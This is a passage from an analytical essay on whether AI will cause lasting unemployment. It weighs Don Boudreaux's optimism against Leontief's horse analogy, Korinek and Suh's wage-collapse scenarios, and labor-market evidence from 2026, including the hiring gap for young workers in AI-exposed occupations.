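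But higher spending creates jobs only if people want more goods and services, and Boudreaux's emphasis on unmet wants holds up well here. Heilbroner thought demand would eventually reach a ceiling. He was reviewing a book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who predicted that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety* that Heilbroner could not imagine families spending ever-growing incomes without the economy turning into "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that people would think of something, given a little warning. His income forecast was too high, but people did keep finding things to spend money on.

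Simon held this view despite his high expectations for computers. According to The American Interest, he predicted in 1956 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Bell also relied on unmet wants, citing an estimate that reaching modest national goals in health, education, transport and other fields by 1975 would cost more than the country's entire expected output.

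Unmet wants explain why there was useful work left for displaced people to do, but total demand was so weak that many of them had to wait until the mid-1960s for someone to pay them to do it. Weak demand accounted for most of the trouble between 1953 and 1964, and Boudreaux gives it too little weight here, as he does with farming.

The Vietnam War complicates the commission's account. The signers had warned that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and The American Interest credits the war with bringing the rate down to 3.4 percent. But unemployment had already fallen by two percentage points before August 1964, when the war was small. War spending also could not have put people to work if machines had made them useless to employers. Bell pointed out that during the Second World War and the Korean War, firms had redesigned jobs to suit whatever workers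 they could get.

The signers were closer to the truth about people who stop looking for work. They thought the number of such people was growing and that few would return. The overall participation rate later rose, largely because women took paid jobs, but Akst notes that the share of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent. Over roughly the same period, the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation, and those of men without a high school diploma fell by 66 percent. Imports, early retirement and the recession of 2008–2009 explain some of these changes, so the figures do not prove that the signers were right about machines. Still, the low unemployment of 1966 was not enough to show that their worry was unfounded for less educated men.

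### Was the memorandum wrong or only early?

The economist Wassily Leontief thought the commission had avoided the hardest question. Reviewing its report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. It would have found that horses had steady work, more oats and shorter hours, and expected these trends to continue. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910. Then cars, trucks and tractors did their work more cheaply, and Leontief argued that no amount of deficit spending could have saved their jobs.

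Leontief argued that demand for goods keeps people in work only while they are the cheaper way to produce some of those goods. This counts against Boudreaux as well as the commission, because Americans still had plenty of unmet wants in 1950 but no longer needed horses to meet them. Leontief did not claim that people had reached the same position as horses. He thought that if they did, the problem would be how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

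For a while, unemployment seemed to prove him right. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, it rose from one business cycle to the next until it passed 10 percent in 1982, when the upward trend ended. Horses had offered employers little besides muscle, but people could do many things that the machines of the time could not.

Martin Ford, whom Boudreaux compared to the Luddites in 2011, thinks this protection is running out. His *Rise of the Robots* (2015) retells the story of the memorandum in a chapter called "Is This Time Different?" Ford regards information technology as "uniquely disruptive" and expects it to take skilled jobs as well as routine ones, which would mean the signers were premature rather than wrong.

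The state of computing in the 1960s supports him. The United States had only about 16,000 computers by the middle of the decade, and the best of them was far weaker than a cheap modern laptop. Bell quoted a *Fortune* writer's finding that, ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a single fully automated process. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries found only 14 that might use computers to control production in the following decade, and eight of those were already highly mechanized. The low unemployment of 1966 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if machines could do most kinds of work.

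But the signers expected cybernation to force radical measures "in the very near future", and they predicted that productivity would grow even faster. Instead, productivity growth slowed to 2 percent a year or less for most of the following decades. They also took the unemployment of the time as proof that the change had started, but its main cause was weak demand. Ford may be right about later machines, but the evidence has to come from what those machines can do.

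## How he applies the precedents to AI

Leontief compared workers to horses, which lost their work once machines could do it more cheaply. Boudreaux instead treats people as a kind of robot. He argues that if human-like robots caused unemployment, real humans would have caused far more of it.

Boudreaux made this argument in April 2017 to a reader who worried that robots were becoming more human-like. "But what's more human-like than humans?" he asked. The American workforce had grown from 62 million in 1950 to 160 million in 2017, and the extra 98 million people could do more or less anything the existing workers could. Yet unemployment was lower than in 1950, and the labor force participation rate was higher.

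In 2018 he used the same idea against Stephen Hawking, who had written that AI would destroy middle-class jobs and leave only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". Boudreaux replied that every baby adds to the world's stock of real intelligence, and that this stock had grown by 280 percent during Hawking's 76 years without leaving most people unemployed. The world's population actually grew by roughly 230 percent, from about 2.3 billion when Hawking was born in 1942 to about 7.6 billion when he died, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

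Boudreaux's comparison is good evidence that the number of jobs isn't fixed. But the 98 million extra workers spent their pay on food, housing and cars that other people were paid to make, whereas the income from a robot goes to its owner, who may spend it on more robots. People also need enough to live on, which limits how far they can undercut one another, while the price of a machine's work only has to cover hardware and electricity.

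The workforce also grew slowly, by about 1.4 percent a year, so employers had time to build workplaces and equipment for the new workers. Computing power grows much faster. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, estimates that it grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007.

Boudreaux conceded in 2017 that humans and robots differ, and that some of the differences "might indeed justify your anxiety", but he didn't say which ones. He left the concession out when he repeated the comparison in 2019.

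John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, shares most of Boudreaux's optimism but draws a more careful lesson from population. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he pointed out that India has far more jobs than the United States because it has far more people, but its wages are very low. He concluded that anyone who wants to worry about the long run should worry about wages, not jobs.

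### Either nobody is poor or there is work to do

Boudreaux's other argument doesn't depend on past cases. He gave the fullest version in a 2015 letter to a home-schooling mother in Colorado who feared that robots would enrich the top 1 percent and wipe out everyone else's jobs. In *My Response to Luddism*, he wrote that being poor means having many unmet wants, so a society full of poor people has plenty of work to do. If robots can do all of it "at prices that everyone can afford", everyone can have what they want and nobody is poor. If they can't, people can still earn a living by working for each other.

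In August 2025, Boudreaux answered a Wall Street Journal reader who thought people would lack the income to buy what AI produced. He replied that such abundance would drive all prices to zero, so nobody would need an income. In the February 2026 letter, he wrote that demand for human labor will last as long as people have wants that AI and other machines "cannot fully satisfy". He is sure that people will always have such wants, and so predicts that employers will keep hiring people to meet them.

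But he doesn't show that those jobs will pay enough to live on. If a person needs ten hours to write a report and AI can produce an equally good one for $20, no customer will pay the person more than $20, or $2 an hour. People will still have unmet wants and there will still be work to do, as Boudreaux expects, but a writer who used to earn $30 an hour will be poor if he has to accept $2 to get this work.

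Boudreaux could answer that the writer would switch to another kind of work. That answer holds if there are enough other jobs that AI does badly or expensively. If AI could do most jobs at a similar discount, most jobs would have a similar limit on pay.

Whether $2 an hour means poverty depends on prices. If AI made everything fifteen times cheaper, $2 would buy what $30 used to. But AI might not make rent or food much cheaper, because housing needs land, food production needs land and energy, and data centers need both. It also matters who owns the machines, because a writer with enough shares in AI companies could live on the dividends.

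Very low wages could also cause the joblessness that Boudreaux denies. A minimum wage above $2 would make the writer's job illegal, and Boudreaux could blame the law for that. But even without such a law, many people would rather retire early or live with relatives than work for $2. They would not count as unemployed, but the labor force participation rate would fall.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Boudreaux's at George Mason, says less work could be good news. He compares 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week, each of which cuts total working time by two-fifths (Lichtenberg 2026). Most people would prefer the three-day week, but only if they could live on three days' pay, so this too depends on the hourly wage.

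### Can wages collapse while everyone works?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out when wages would rise and when they would fall. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks of differing complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time.

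In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first. Production requires all the tasks, so when machines do more of the simple ones, people who do the rest become more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. If automation advances faster than firms can build machines, some people end up doing tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to the return on the capital that could do the same work. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

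| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

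Land and minerals make the outlook worse because nobody can produce more of them. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

Restrepo is more hopeful about total pay. In his model, AI can eventually do all work, and nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, much like the writer competing with the $20 report. But computing power is scarce and has other uses, so human work keeps some value. He argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI, because workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before.

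This is close to Boudreaux's point that poor people can work for each other. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if production also needs land or other scarce resources, since the zone would have to bid for them against the AI economy. He expects any loss from this to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Some workers could still lose a lot, because pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that required it. Output would keep growing after wages stopped growing, so the labor share would approach zero and almost all income would go to the owners of computing power.

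Before AGI, workers in Restrepo's model produce everything with labor alone, while workers in Korinek and Suh's model already have capital. The second assumption is closer to modern life, because most Americans could not earn their present wages in an AI-free zone that also had no factories, tractors or offices.

Neither model has any unemployment, because everyone works at whatever wage the market sets. Both therefore assume Boudreaux's conclusion, and wages can still collapse in them. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, allow for unemployment. In their model, AI learns from workers, makes them more productive, and displaces them if renegotiation fails. Using American data, they calculate that productivity would triple and employment would fall by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. The model shows that economists can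 derive lasting unemployment without assuming a fixed amount of work. It doesn't show that this outcome is likely, because the model also has an outcome in which AI improves without limit and employment grows.

### When machines do the thinking

In the past, displaced workers moved from farms to factories and from factories to offices. In *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, Kevin Drum objects that people could do this because the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle and still needed brains. He writes that true AI could do anything a brain can, including any new jobs that AI creates, so he expects mass unemployment.

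Drum treats this as true by definition, but AI that can do a job won't necessarily do it more cheaply than a person. His reasoning supports a fall in wages better than mass unemployment. Still, he has found the weakest point in the historical argument, because most workers displaced last time moved into work that relied on thinking.

Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017 with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. As a junior staffer in the 1990s, he wrote short analyses and memos, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that job. It could not brief the president or testify to Congress. This is his own judgment, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. If he is right, the council would still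 need people for meetings and persuasion, but its staff could be much smaller.

A separate worry is how fast AI could displace workers. Farm employment fell slowly enough for retirement to account for most of the decline, whereas Anton Korinek, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, warns that "AI may give us only a few years". The job market has not changed that quickly so far. A 2026 Brookings review found that the mix of occupations had shifted over the previous three years about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

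The cost of AI may change much faster. Korinek and Suh note that the performance of the best computer chips has doubled about every two years for sixty years, and that better algorithms have added to the gains. If the price of the $20 report fell to $2 within a year, the writer could charge no more than 20 cents an hour. Finished reports also need checking, so their price would probably fall more slowly. But even a slower fall could give firms good reason to replace workers whose wages had not risen, which weakens Selgin's argument that scarce labor leads firms to automate.

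### The labor market in 2026

Overall unemployment has behaved much as Boudreaux would expect. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a paper from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could plausibly affect. It reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were causing widespread job losses, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

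A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) also found no damage. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, then matched the answers to official records. AI adoption had no effect on hours or earnings, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. But the study predates the AI systems of 2026, and a survey of employed people is poorly suited to finding people who were never hired.

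The clearest signs of harm are in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

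Firms mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly to assist their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT. The SIEPR researchers cite two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, so rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI probably explains some of the gap, though nobody has established how much.

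This gap is compatible with Boudreaux's claim, because he accepts that technology destroys particular jobs. But it reverses what happened to the hand-weavers, who were stuck while their children could learn new trades. This time, experienced workers have kept their jobs and young people are struggling to get started. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

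Restrepo predicts that AI will push down labor's share of income, but that share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

### The economists' letter of 2026

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement. Brynjolfsson and Korinek were among its organizers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signers wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that "large-scale job displacement" was one of the risks. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to steer AI so that it complements people.

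Two of Boudreaux's colleagues at George Mason reportedly signed the statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Tyler Cowen as a signer, and FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) names both Cowen and Tabarrok. Boudreaux does not appear to have commented on it.

His colleagues who signed don't necessarily disagree with him about lasting unemployment. Displacement can be temporary, and Cowen does not consider mass unemployment the main problem, according to Fortune's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). But unlike Boudreaux, the signers think that AI could be a bigger and faster change than any of the precedents, and that governments should prepare for it.

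Cochrane responded, "You must be kidding," and wrote that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine. On the Cato podcast he complained that the signers had not identified any market failure, which economists normally expect before they recommend regulation. He warned that governments tend to slow new technology down to protect existing businesses and workers. With American unemployment at 4.1 percent, he saw no reason to act before problems appeared. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, argued that the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so redirecting it should come first.

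Cochrane is right that the statement contains no specific policy and that unemployment gives little reason for alarm. But his advice to wait assumes that trouble would come slowly enough for governments to respond. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly for several years before they collapse. One would expect healthy figures in 2026 whether the economy is in the early years of that scenario or AI turns out like the tractor.
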